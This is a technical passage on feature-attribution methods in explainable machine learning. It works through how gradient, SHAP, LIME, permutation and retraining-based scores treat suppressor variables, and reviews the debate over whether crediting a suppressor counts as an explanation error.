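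Researchers have argued that suppressors occur in photographs but have not measured how common they are or how much they help. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests that parts of the background that show the lighting could act as suppressors. Haufe and colleagues also suggest weather and objects that partly hide the one the model has to recognise. The mechanism is plausible, since a dark patch in a photograph of skin might be a mole or a shadow, and the brightness of the surroundings can help a model tell which.

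### Many features, large samples

An image has thousands of pixels, so a model can get most of the benefit of a strong suppressor by averaging many weak ones. Suppose lighting is the distractor in an informative pixel and has a correlation of 0.75 with it. Each background pixel is a poor measure of the lighting, with a correlation of 0.4, so its correlation with the informative pixel is only 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. If the background pixels have nothing else in common, using one of them to correct the informative pixel improves its correlation with the target by 5%, using ten improves it by 26%, and using a hundred improves it by 47%. The limit is 51%, which a perfect measurement of the lighting would give.

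Whether a model can learn this depends on how much data it has. In the first row of the table, the suppressor raises the correlation from 0.30 to 0.31, which increases R² by about 0.009. A standard significance test would need about 800 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, compared with about 55 for the suppressor in the third row.

With fewer cases, a weak suppressor is hard to tell from overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data that don't recur in new cases. Adding a column of random numbers to a linear model with one feature also raises R² on the training data. The average rise would be about 0.016 in a sample of 58, nearly twice what the real suppressor contributes, and about 0.0001 in a sample of 10,000, roughly a hundredth of the real contribution. Large datasets remove much of this problem, but neighbouring pixels and electrodes are often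 highly correlated, so the weights of individual features can remain unstable even when the model predicts well.

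## What do attribution methods report when a model uses a suppressor?

Most of the common attribution methods give a suppressor a substantial score, and some give it a larger score than the informative feature it corrects. Wilming and colleagues showed this algebraically by writing down the best possible model for a problem with only two features and deriving each method's output for it.

### Two features with shared noise

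The target z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the features are:

x₁ = z + η₁

x₂ = η₂

The two noise terms, η₁ and η₂, are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. So x₂ contains no information about the target, but it helps estimate the noise in x₁, much as knowing what a patient ate for breakfast helps explain a high glucose reading. The calculations below use c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5 unless otherwise noted.

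The best estimate of η₁ from x₂ is k·x₂, where k = c·s₁/s₂, or about 1.012. Subtracting this estimate from x₁ leaves the target plus a remainder, the part of η₁ that cannot be predicted from x₂. This remainder has variance s₁²(1 − c²) = 0.288 and is uncorrelated with x₂. Because the noise is normally distributed, the remainder is also independent of x₂, so x₂ provides no further information about the target after the subtraction. The best classifier predicts 1 if x₁ − k·x₂ is positive and −1 if it is negative, so its weights are proportional to (1, −k).

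Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes none of the decisions. Wilming and colleagues scale them to unit length, so that their squares add up to 1, which gives this model:

f(x) = 0.70·x₁ − 0.71·x₂

The feature with no information about the target has the slightly larger weight.

A classifier that uses only x₁ makes a mistake whenever η₁ is large enough to reverse the sign of the target. Because η₁ has a standard deviation of 0.89, this happens in about 13% of cases. The subtraction reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.54 and the error rate to about 3%. Accuracy is 87% with x₁ alone, 50% with x₂ alone and 97% with both.

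The size of a suppressor's weight is a poor measure of how much the suppressor improves accuracy. If c were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the unit-length weights would be 0.89 and −0.45. The weight of x₂ would still be half the size of x₁'s, but including x₂ would raise accuracy only from 87% to 89%.

The noise alone determines the ratio between the weights. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) point out that the distractor generally largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. The weights show how to extract the target, but not which features contain it. Nearly the same weights would be best if x₂ were −z plus noise, with the noise in the two features equally strong but independent. Both features would then be informative, and the best weights would be 0.71 and −0.71. A method that computes its scores from the weights alone must therefore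 give nearly the same scores in both cases.

### The scores for one case

Local methods explain individual cases, so suppose x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1. Based on x₁ alone, the probability that the target is 1 is 78%. But given x₂, the estimated noise in x₁ is about 1.01, and subtracting it leaves −0.51. The probability that the target is 1 falls to 3%. The model's output is −0.36, so it predicts −1.

The table gives each method's scores for this case, followed by the global scores, which are the same for every case. Scores in different rows are not always in the same units, so the useful comparison is between x₁ and x₂ within a row. The weights are w₁ = 0.70 and w₂ = −0.71.

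| Method | Formula for x₂ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local** | | | |
| Gradient, LIME | w₂ | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 | w₂·x₂ | 0.35 | −0.71 |
| Marginal SHAP | w₂·x₂ | 0.35 | −0.71 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | w₂·x₂ | 0.35 | −0.71 |
| Partial dependence, read off at this case | w₂·x₂ | 0.35 | −0.71 |
| Counterfactual (change needed) | −f(x)·w₂ | +0.25 | −0.26 |
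| Conditional SHAP | ½·w₂·(x₂ − expected x₂ given x₁) | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| **Global** | | | |
| Permutation importance | 2·w₂²·s₂² | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Removal without retraining | w₂²·s₂² | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Removal with retraining | gain in R² | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Shapley value of R² with retraining | half the gain in R² | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Every method in the table gives x₂ a nonzero score. Wilming and colleagues also studied a few methods that give it a score of zero, all of which use the correlations in the training data.

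### Methods that follow the weights

The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so it is the same for every input. Kindermans and colleagues show that two related methods for images, DeConvNet and Guided BackProp, also reduce to the weights when the model is linear.

Because f is linear, the linear model that LIME fits to f's outputs recovers f's weights, apart from any common scaling. The correlation between the features doesn't change this, because f applies the same weights wherever LIME places its altered copies of the input.

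Because the gradient is constant, each integrated gradients score is the weight times the difference between the feature and its baseline. From a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are 0.35 and −0.71, which add up to the output of −0.36, as the method requires. Wilming and colleagues print a different formula, which contains the squares of the feature values. It cannot be right, because its scores for this case add up to −0.27. Their conclusion still holds with the correct formula, except that x₂ gets a score of zero if its baseline equals its actual value, so an analyst who chose a baseline of (0, 1) would see no sign of the suppressor.

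Marginal SHAP, the usual version of SHAP, fills in a missing feature without regard to the other one. Both features average 0 here, so setting x₂ to 1 changes the average output by −0.71, whether x₂ is set before or after x₁. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) derives the general formula, weight times the feature's distance from its mean, for linear models with independent features. Marginal SHAP gives the same result for correlated features because it ignores the correlation.

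A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes as one feature varies, while the other keeps its usual range of values. For x₂, the plot is a straight line with a slope of −0.71. In the data, however, the average output is 0 at every value of x₂, because the output is 0.70 times the sum of the target and the remainder, both of which are independent of x₂. The plot slopes downwards because it combines high values of x₂ with low values of x₁ more often than the data do. A reader might wrongly conclude from it that cases with a high x₂ tend to get low outputs.

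In a linear model, layer-wise relevance propagation gives each feature a score equal to its weight times its value. In the simplest suppressor problem, x₁ − x₂ recovers the target exactly. If the target is 0.5 and the distractor is 3, the scores are 3.5 and −3. Kindermans and colleagues explain that the distractor cancels when the model adds the weighted inputs but remains in the separate scores, where it can be much larger than the signal. They blame this for the noisy look of heatmaps made with the method's basic rule.

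A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision. The shortest path to the boundary between the two predictions follows the direction of the weights, so it changes both features by nearly the same amount. Here it ends at x₁ = 0.75 and x₂ = 0.74. (Wilming and colleagues' printed formula gives a point that is not on the boundary.) The shortest path depends on the distance measure. This one uses ordinary straight-line distance, but under a measure that accounts for the correlation between the features, only x₁ would change.

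Haufe and colleagues warn against treating counterfactual changes as advice about the real world. In the glucose example, a counterfactual might combine a lower reading with a larger breakfast to turn a prediction of diabetes into a healthy one. Making those changes could alter the model's output, but not whether the patient has diabetes.

### Taking the correlation into account

Aas and colleagues warn that assuming that features are independent can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They propose a conditional version of SHAP, which fills in a missing feature with values that are likely given the known features. For a suppressor, this can make the scores more lopsided.

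The calculation needs the expected output for each set of known features:

| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| x₁ = 0.5 | 0.38 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 |
| Both | −0.36 |

If only x₂ is known, the expected value of x₁ is 1.01 and the two features' contributions to the output cancel, so adding x₂ first doesn't change the output. Adding it second changes the output by −0.74, so its average contribution is −0.37. Adding x₁ first raises the output by 0.38 and adding it second lowers the output by 0.36, so its average contribution is 0.01. Conditional SHAP therefore attributes almost the entire prediction to x₂, which contains no information about the target.

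In general, the score of the suppressor x₂ is half its weight times the difference between its actual value and the value expected from x₁, so the score is zero only when the two values are equal.

Martin and Haufe find the same effect when they apply Shapley values to the probability of diabetes rather than to the output of a particular model. The patient in the breakfast example has a glucose reading of 135 after eating 110 g of carbohydrate. Knowing only the reading raises the probability of diabetes from 15% to 37%. Knowing only the breakfast leaves it at 15%, and knowing both lowers it to 0.07%. Breakfast therefore gets a score of about −18 percentage points, half of the drop from 37% to 0.07%, and glucose gets +3.5 points. A reader could easily take the large negative score to mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes, the kind of misreading that concerns Martin and Haufe.

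### Shuffling or removing a feature

For permutation importance, Wilming and colleagues measure how much shuffling a feature increases the average squared difference between the model's output and the target. The increases are:

- x₁: 2·w₁ + 2·w₂²·s₂² = 1.41 + 0.51 ≈ 1.91
- x₂: 2·w₂²·s₂² ≈ 0.51

Shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation, which produces the term that appears in both lines. Shuffling x₁ also removes the model's only information about the target, which adds another 1.41.

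Shuffling x₂ reduces accuracy from 97% to 81%, below the 87% that x₁ achieves alone. The model still subtracts x₂, but the value now comes from a different case, so the subtraction adds more noise instead of cancelling the noise in x₁.

The simplest way to remove a feature from a linear model is to set its weight to zero. Removing x₂ this way increases the squared error by 0.25, compared with 1.02 for x₁, and leaves accuracy at 87%. For images, the corresponding procedure is called pixel flipping, and researchers often use it to test the faithfulness of other attribution methods. Haufe and colleagues point out that a method that gives x₂ a high score will pass such a test, because removing x₂ makes the predictions worse.

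### Retraining the model

Permutation and removal test a model trained on both features. An alternative is to train a separate model on each set of features and compare how well the models predict, usually by R². Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, trace the use of Shapley values for this purpose to a 1980 proposal by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who did not mention Shapley. The proposal was to average the improvement in R² from adding a feature over every order in which the features can be added.

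With two features, there are only two orders. A classical suppressor that comes first adds nothing, because it has no association with the target. If it comes second, it adds the whole gain from using both features instead of the informative one alone. Its Shapley value is therefore:

½ × 0 + ½ × (R² with both − R² with the informative feature alone)

A classical suppressor always gets half of the gain, and the informative feature gets the other half plus everything it explains alone. The suppressor's share is ½·r²·rₚₛ²/(1 − rₚₛ²), where r is the informative feature's correlation with the target and rₚₛ is its correlation with the suppressor.

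In the two-feature problem, R² is 1/1.8 = 0.556 with x₁ alone and 1/1.288 = 0.776 with both features, a gain of 0.221. x₂ gets half of the gain, 0.110, and x₁ gets the other half plus its original 0.556, for a total of 0.666.

Wilming and colleagues' published formula instead gives x₂ a negative share, about −0.11. This is impossible here because R² never falls when a regression gains a feature and, as Acemoglu and colleagues explain, a Shapley value cannot be negative if adding a feature never makes the fit worse. The mistake seems to come from the weights. Wilming and colleagues start from a formula that multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's correlation with the target and adds up the results. This sum equals R² only if the weights come from a regression on standardized features, but they use the unit-length weights. They also report a score of zero for x₂ when they reuse the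 full model instead of retraining. Martin and Haufe note that this result holds only for that example and that approximation.

Leave-one-out importance also uses retraining, but it only measures how much R² falls when a feature is removed from the full set. It gives x₂ the entire 0.22 gain and x₁ the model's full R² of 0.78. The two scores add up to more than the model's R² because the gain requires both features, so it is counted in both scores.

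These results change if the data contain m identical copies of x₂. The suppressors then get the gain only if x₁ comes before all of them, which happens in one of every m + 1 orders. With nine copies, their Shapley values add up to a tenth of the gain instead of half. Each copy's leave-one-out importance is zero because any other copy can replace it. If an image's background pixels all record the same lighting, both methods could make them look unimportant even if the model needed at least one of them.

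*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) describes a different situation that produces the same kind of scores. Students get 4 exam points for doing their homework and 2 for attending a review session, but those who do their homework tend to skip the session. This exactly offsets the benefit of attending, so students average 3 points whether or not they attend. Attendance by itself explains none of the variance in exam results, homework by itself explains 75%, and the two together explain all of it. Leave-one-out importance gives attendance the whole gain of 25 percentage points, while the Shapley value gives it half. Like a classical suppressor, attendance has no marginal association with the result, but it does earn students points. The scores alone do not show whether a feature cancels noise or has a real effect that another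 feature hides.

### Why a ranking does not help

Looking only at the highest-scoring features and ignoring their exact scores can still mislead. In an example from Wilming and colleagues with c = −0.8, s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, the unit-length weights are about 0.44 for the informative feature and 0.90 for the suppressor. The suppressor therefore ranks first, with about twice the weight of the informative feature.

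This ranking depends partly on the units. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres makes the values a hundred times larger and the weight a hundred times smaller. If an analyst rescales both features to the same standard deviation, the suppressor's weight is always smaller, because the ratio between the weights equals the correlation between the features.

However, rescaling does not fix the rankings for individual predictions. Marginal SHAP scores don't depend on the units, and with the original numbers, the suppressor's score is larger in absolute value than the informative feature's in about a quarter of cases.

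A suppressor can also displace a weaker informative feature from a global ranking. Suppose the model has a third feature, x₃, equal to the target plus independent noise with variance 4. By itself, x₃ gives the right answer in 69% of cases. The best model with all three features has an accuracy of 97.3%. Shuffling x₃ reduces this by about 1 percentage point, while shuffling the suppressor, x₂, reduces it by 15. An expert shown only the top two features would see x₁ and x₂, but not x₃.

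Keeping only x₁ and x₂ would make sense if the aim were accuracy, since together they reach 97%, compared with 89% for x₁ and x₃. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which features are needed for accurate prediction, but not to which ones are associated with the target.

### Beyond the two-feature problem

These formulas apply to a linear model, normally distributed noise and a suppressor with no information about the target. The best possible model for this problem is linear, so a neural network trained on enough of the same data would learn nearly the same decision rule, and attribution methods that follow the weights would give similar relative scores. The formulas do not give the scores for problems that need a nonlinear model.

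Martin and Haufe provide some evidence that the effect does not require normal noise. They generated 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and noise from a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. In each system, they compared one feature's regression weight with and without a second feature in the model. When the second feature was mainly a collider between the first feature and the target, including it usually changed the weight a lot.

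They also simulated a nonlinear problem in which a model predicts diabetes from fasting glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). In the simulation, a high BMI makes diabetes more likely, and BMI by itself is positively associated with the disease. But its Shapley values are mostly negative at high BMI, because BMI also raises glucose directly, so a high glucose reading is weaker evidence of diabetes in a patient with a high BMI. BMI is informative by itself, so it is a suppressor only in the wider sense, but the effect of the other features is still strong enough to reverse the sign of its score.

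Real suppressors often contain some information about the target. Wilming and colleagues consider this case by adding a small part of the target to x₂, so that x₂ = ε·z + η₂. They say the correct importance score is then unclear, except that it should not be zero.

With the same noise as before and ε = 0.1, x₂ alone predicts the target correctly in 56% of cases. A high value of x₂ is now weak evidence that the target is 1, but the best model still gives x₂ a negative weight, almost as large in magnitude as x₁'s. Accuracy with both features falls from 97% to 95% because subtracting x₂ now removes some of the signal along with the noise.

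When ε reaches about 0.63, the two effects balance and the best weight for x₂ is exactly zero, although x₂ alone is right in 81% of cases. The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients, marginal SHAP and permutation importance all give x₂ zero because the model ignores it. Shapley values of R² with retraining give it 0.22 of a total of 0.56, because x₂ predicts well when it is the first feature added. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) notes that a variable with a weight of zero can have a positive Shapley value. An expert who expected to see x₂ would be right that it predicts the outcome in this data, but the model does not use it.

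## Is it an error to call a suppressor important?

Haufe and colleagues consider it an error for an attribution method to give a suppressor a nonzero score, while other researchers would call the same score correct. Both sides accept that the suppressor improves the predictions, but they disagree about what a reader should be able to conclude when a method marks a feature as important.

### The case for requiring an association with the target

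Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed the criterion at the centre of the dispute. They argue that influence on a model's output is not enough to make a feature important, and that the feature must also be statistically related to the target. This is the statistical association property, under which a nonzero score for a single feature must indicate a marginal association with the target:

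eⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ P(Y | Xⱼ) ≠ P(Y)

Here eⱼ is the score of feature Xⱼ, and Y is the target. Scores calculated from data contain random error, so only statistically significant scores count.

The property requires only that any feature with a nonzero score be associated with the target. A method may still give zero to an associated feature, since the model may not use it. Even a method that gave every feature a score of zero would have the property. The property therefore rules out one kind of false alarm but doesn't determine the right scores.

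The argument that it is an error starts from how people read explanations. If a method marks a brain region as important for predicting a neurological disease, readers will typically assume that the region is correlated with the disease, or even causes it. Wilming and colleagues also imagine a disease that is equally common in men and women, with a physiological marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker for that difference. A clinician who sees sex among the important features may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

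They call this reading "a minimal assumption that (as we believe) humans typically make", which is a belief about people rather than a finding. The belief is plausible, because the doctor in the flu example judges the model this way. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which practitioners chose between explanation methods mostly on superficial grounds, such as the year of publication or agreement with their own intuition. People who choose a method that way probably don't check how it defines importance.

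Haufe and colleagues also argue that three common uses of attributions, including model checking, presuppose the property. If a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex, it may be exploiting a link between sex and job performance, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature. The score is compatible with both. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly notes that a watermark in an image can act purely as a suppressor, and that attributions alone cannot distinguish this from shortcut learning.

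Feature attributions are also used for scientific discovery. A biologist who tests the top-ranked features in the laboratory expects them to be related to the disease, and would waste an experiment on a suppressor.

The remaining use of attributions is choosing interventions, such as which circumstances a rejected loan applicant should change. Changing a suppressor affects only the model's output, although people usually assume that such a change would also affect the real chance of repayment.

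These arguments are convincing as warnings, but "presuppose" is too strong for interventions. In the exam example from König and colleagues, attending the review session helps students but has no marginal association with the results, because skipped homework offsets the benefit. A method with the statistical association property would have to give attendance a score of zero, even though it would be good to advise students to attend. Wilming and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that effects can cancel, but considered such cases "rather irrelevant in practice". Exact cancellation is surely rare, but a classical suppressor also has an association of exactly zero, so rarity is an awkward reason to dismiss cancelling effects and not suppressors.

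### The case for describing the model

The opposing view is that an attribution should describe the model, and the model does use the suppressor. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give this view a causal basis. They distinguish a real property of a person or object from the number entered into the algorithm. The property may be a cause of the target, an effect of it or neither. The number is always a cause of the output, because the algorithm computes the output from it.

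In the breakfast example, suppose the glucose reading is 135 and a nurse corrects the carbohydrate entry from 60 g to 110 g. The predicted probability of diabetes falls from 66% to 0.07%. An attribution that gave carbohydrate a score of zero would hide the reason for the change.

Janzing and colleagues use an example to argue how Shapley values should handle missing features. Two binary features are always equal, and the model outputs x₁. Conditional SHAP divides the credit equally, so when both features are 1 and the output is ½ above its average, each feature gets ¼. Marginal SHAP ignores the correlation and gives x₂ zero, which is right if the question is what the model does, because the model never uses x₂.

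This view also helps with finding faults. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained a model on 20 features that were all independent of the target. With little training data, the model learned chance patterns. Marginal SHAP showed which features the model relied on. Permutation importance on new data gave all 20 features scores of about zero, because none of them helped the predictions. If the statistical association property refers to the wider population, a method that has it would also have to score these features as unimportant. An auditor checking whether a model relies on bed numbers needs a method without the property.

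### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is right in general. They call marginal SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data", and recommend choosing between them based on the application.

For their example about the model, they trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site to predict loan default. They then let each hypothetical applicant replace up to ten features with their average values, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted risk fell much faster when features were ordered by marginal SHAP. This follows from the algebra, because a feature's marginal SHAP score in a logistic regression is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log odds change when the applicant replaces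 it with the average. The experiment measured only the predicted risk, so it does not show that any applicant would become more likely to repay.

Their example of explaining the data is a search for genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of those genes. The model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP could credit a gene the model dropped if it was correlated with one the model kept.

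Conditional SHAP can also credit a feature that the model never received. Chen and colleagues used a survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP gave body mass index a substantial score. They suggest that this effect could help detect a model that depends on a sensitive attribute through features correlated with it.

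*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy, but neither option gives Haufe and colleagues what they want. In the two-feature problem, conditional SHAP attributed almost the entire prediction to the suppressor, even though "true to the data" sounds like the statistical association property. It did so because it shares credit among correlated features, and a suppressor is correlated with the feature it corrects. The gene experiment could hardly have exposed this problem. Its simulated response was a sum of gene levels plus noise, so no gene was a contaminated measurement of the response that another gene could correct.

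### Relevance in feature selection

Researchers who select features for a model usually define the relevant ones as the Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting the target. A suppressor belongs to this set because it adds information once the feature it corrects is known.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, turn this into a requirement they call the minimal axiom: a feature's importance score should be zero if and only if the feature is independent of the target given all the other features. They say the axiom captures the view, shared by most of the literature, that importance should at least be related to predictive power.

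No method can satisfy both the minimal axiom and the statistical association property whenever the data contain a classical suppressor. The suppressor has a conditional association with the target but no marginal one, so the axiom requires a nonzero score and the property requires a score of zero.

Both groups complain that Shapley values produce false positives, but they mean different features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give an example with two features that have a correlation of 0.6, where the target depends on only one of them. They object that the other feature gets a positive score although it adds nothing. The statistical association property allows that score because the redundant feature is associated with the target.

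The table applies each criterion to examples from earlier sections. Its entries hold if the model in the grey-hair example also receives the patient's exact age and ignores hair colour, and if the model in the bed-number example learned a chance pattern.

| Feature | Marginal association | Adds information to the other features | Statistical association property | Minimal axiom | Describing the model |
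|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey hair | Yes | No | Any score allowed | Zero | Zero |
| Breakfast | No | Yes | Zero | Nonzero | Nonzero |
| Bed number | No | No | Zero | Zero | Nonzero |

Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that importance is partly subjective. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area give overlapping information about a house's price. Someone who wants to know what each contributes uniquely should discount both, but someone who only wants useful predictors has no reason to.

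### What faithfulness tests measure

Researchers often use faithfulness tests to try to settle whether an attribution is correct. Most of these tests remove features and measure the effect on the model. In pixel flipping, the tester blanks out the pixels with the highest scores and runs the same model again. A deletion curve plots the output or accuracy as the tester removes features in order of their scores, and a steep early fall counts in favour of the attribution method. Remove-and-retrain tests fit a new model after each removal, so the result does not depend on how the old model handles blanked-out inputs.

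The previous section showed that a method that credits a suppressor passes the basic test. In the two-feature problem, removing x₂ lowers accuracy from 97% to 87% whether or not the model is retrained.

The test can also count against a method that has the statistical association property. Suppose the model also has x₃, the weakly informative third feature from the previous section. Retraining without x₂ lowers accuracy from 97.3% to 89%, while retraining without x₃ lowers it only to 97%. A method that gives x₃ a positive score and x₂ a score of zero would therefore look unfaithful.

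The verdict can change when the tester removes several features in a row. The table compares two rankings, with retraining at every step. The last column shows the reverse procedure, which starts with no features and adds them from the top of the ranking.

| Ranking | Accuracy as features are removed | Accuracy as features are added |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 69%, 69%, 50% | 87%, 97%, 97.3% |
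| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 69%, 50%, 50% | 87%, 89%, 97.3% |

The removal test favours ranking the suppressor last, since x₂ is useless once x₁ is gone, while the addition test favours ranking it second. If the model isn't retrained, removing x₁ lowers accuracy to 54%, and then removing x₂ raises it to 69%, because the model was still subtracting x₂ after x₁ was gone.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that faithfulness tests share the limitations of the methods they are meant to assess. That criticism is fair if a tester presents a good result as proof that the highlighted features are related to the target. But Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's reasoning, and by that definition it is correct to credit a suppressor. The tests can't distinguish a feature that contains information about the target from one that cancels noise in another feature, because removing either can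 degrade the model's predictions equally.

### What it means to use a feature

It is even open to question whether the model "uses" a suppressor. In Haufe and colleagues' example, x₁ = y − x₂, and the best model gives both features a weight of 1 and recovers the target y exactly. Its output is therefore independent of the suppressor x₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) makes the same observation about a model that subtracts the suppressor.

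A biased aptitude test can serve as an illustration. Suppose that two groups of applicants are equally competent on average, but the test is unfair to group A and takes 5 points off everybody in it. The model adds the 5 points back. An applicant from group A who scores 70 and one from group B who scores 75 both get an output of 75, which is what each deserves. Whether the model uses group membership depends on the test applied:

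| Test | Result | Does the model use group membership? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the group entry but not the test score | The output changes by 5 | Yes |
| Compare outputs between the groups | The averages are equal | No |
| Remove group membership and retrain | Predictions get worse, and group A gets lower ones | Yes |
| Imagine the same person in the other group, taking the same test | The score and the correction both change, and the output stays the same | No |

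Janzing and colleagues' argument relies on the meaning in the first row, and faithfulness tests with retraining rely on the meaning in the third. Haufe and colleagues use the other two when they question whether a model "bases its decision" on such a feature. A rule against employers consulting group membership would prohibit this model, while a rule against treating equally competent people unequally would seem to require something like it.

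The main result does not depend on perfect cancellation, which is unusual. The errors of a least-squares linear model are uncorrelated with every feature in the model, at least in the data used to fit it. A classical suppressor is also uncorrelated with the target. Since the model's output is the target minus the error, the output must be uncorrelated with the suppressor too, even if the suppressor has a large weight.

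### Features that are informative only together

The main objection to the statistical association property is that it also excludes features that matter only in combination. Ewald and colleagues use exclusive-or (XOR), a rule that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
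| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

As with the two switches of the hallway lamp, neither feature alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. A method with the statistical association property must give both switches zero, so it would identify no important features in a model that is always right.

Martin and Haufe accept the objection and give their own example, in which the target is the product of two independent features, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The example does not work as printed, because the product is never 1 when x₁ is 0 and is 1 half the time when x₁ is 1, which makes x₁ informative by itself. If the values were −1 and 1 instead, the product would be equivalent to XOR and neither feature would be informative by itself, as they intended.

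Photographs can have a structure similar to XOR. In 2021 Wilming and colleagues pointed out that the objects in different classes of image may appear in the same places. Each pixel could then have nearly the same range of values in every class, and the useful information would be in how the pixels vary together. In the extreme case, no pixel would be eligible for a nonzero score. The objection also affects scientific discovery, one of the uses that Haufe and colleagues want to protect. Their example is a disease that depends on a complex interaction between unknown genetic factors, and such factors might have no marginal association with the disease.

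The property as defined applies only to single features. One could score groups of features instead, which would capture the association between the pair of switches and the lamp, but this would not exclude the suppressor, because glucose and breakfast as a pair are also associated with diabetes.

A better statistical criterion cannot separate the two cases in general either. Suppose the target is a secret bit, x₂ is a random key, and x₁ is an encrypted bit, equal to the XOR of the secret and the key. Every combination of the three values has the same probability as in the table above. The key is unrelated to the secret and only helps decrypt x₁, so it is a suppressor under Martin and Haufe's causal definition. A light switch, by contrast, is a real cause of the target. Since the data are identical, any method that uses only the data and the model must treat the key and the switch alike,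 and telling them apart requires causal knowledge.

### When the association is almost zero

Another objection is that real features are rarely completely unassociated with the target. Wilming and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they do not expect suppressors in practice to be perfectly uncorrelated with it. Whether a feature is eligible for a nonzero score then depends on the sample. If a feature has a correlation of 0.03 with the target, a standard test at the 5% level has about a 10% chance of detecting the association in a small hospital's 500 cases and an 85% chance in a national registry's 10,000.

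The choice of test also matters. If a disease is most common among people with very low or very high values of a feature, the correlation may be zero even though the feature is informative. In 2021, Wilming and colleagues therefore recommended tests that can detect any form of dependence. When many features are tested, some unrelated features will pass by chance. In an image of 10,000 pixels, all unrelated to the target, about 500 would pass a test at the 5% level without a correction for the number of tests.

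A more serious problem is that the property offers no protection once the association is real, however weak. In the two-feature problem with ε = 0.1, high values of x₂ make a target of 1 slightly more likely, but x₂ still gets a large negative weight. The property allows a method to report this weight as the importance of x₂, and a reader could easily take the minus sign to mean that high values of x₂ make a target of 1 less likely. This may be the more common situation among real suppressors.

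### A necessary condition for some purposes

Haufe and colleagues, who defend the property, describe it as "a necessary, though not sufficient, requirement" for the uses they discuss. Two examples show why it is not sufficient. In the newsgroup data, the word "Posting" was strongly associated with messages about atheism, so a method with the property could highlight it. A symptom is likewise associated with its disease, but treating the symptom may leave the disease unchanged.

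Martin and Haufe go further and say that measuring importance one feature at a time is not enough, because a model's performance depends on how its features work together. They propose using causal knowledge to decide which conditional associations should count.

In 2021, Wilming and colleagues also conceded that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging. Haufe and colleagues mention a developer who wants to delete unused features and so needs a list of everything the model uses. A suppressor belongs on that list, since deleting it would make the predictions worse. But they reject presenting such a list to a physician as though it answered the physician's question.

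Chen and colleagues consider marginal SHAP the best choice for most applications because, they argue, the aim is usually to explain the model itself. The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about what users want to know, and neither side has much evidence on that.

### Marginal and conditional questions

Ewald and colleagues replace the question of whether a feature is important with more specific ones. In their example, a doctor has measurements of several biomarkers and a model that predicts a disease. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, which is a marginal question. The doctor may also have conditional questions, such as whether a biomarker is still needed when all the others are available, or whether a particular set of others could replace it.

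They conclude that no importance score can give insight into more than one of these types of association at once. A suppressor such as breakfast shows why, because its score must be zero if scores are zero exactly when a feature has no marginal association with the target, but nonzero if they are zero exactly when a feature adds nothing to the others.

Some methods answer one of the questions, if the model has the lowest possible error on its chosen measure. Comparing a model trained on a single feature with a model that has none answers the marginal question, and removing a feature from the full set and retraining answers the conditional one. A Shapley value based on conditional expectations combines many comparisons, so a nonzero value shows only that the feature adds information to at least one set of other features, possibly the empty set.

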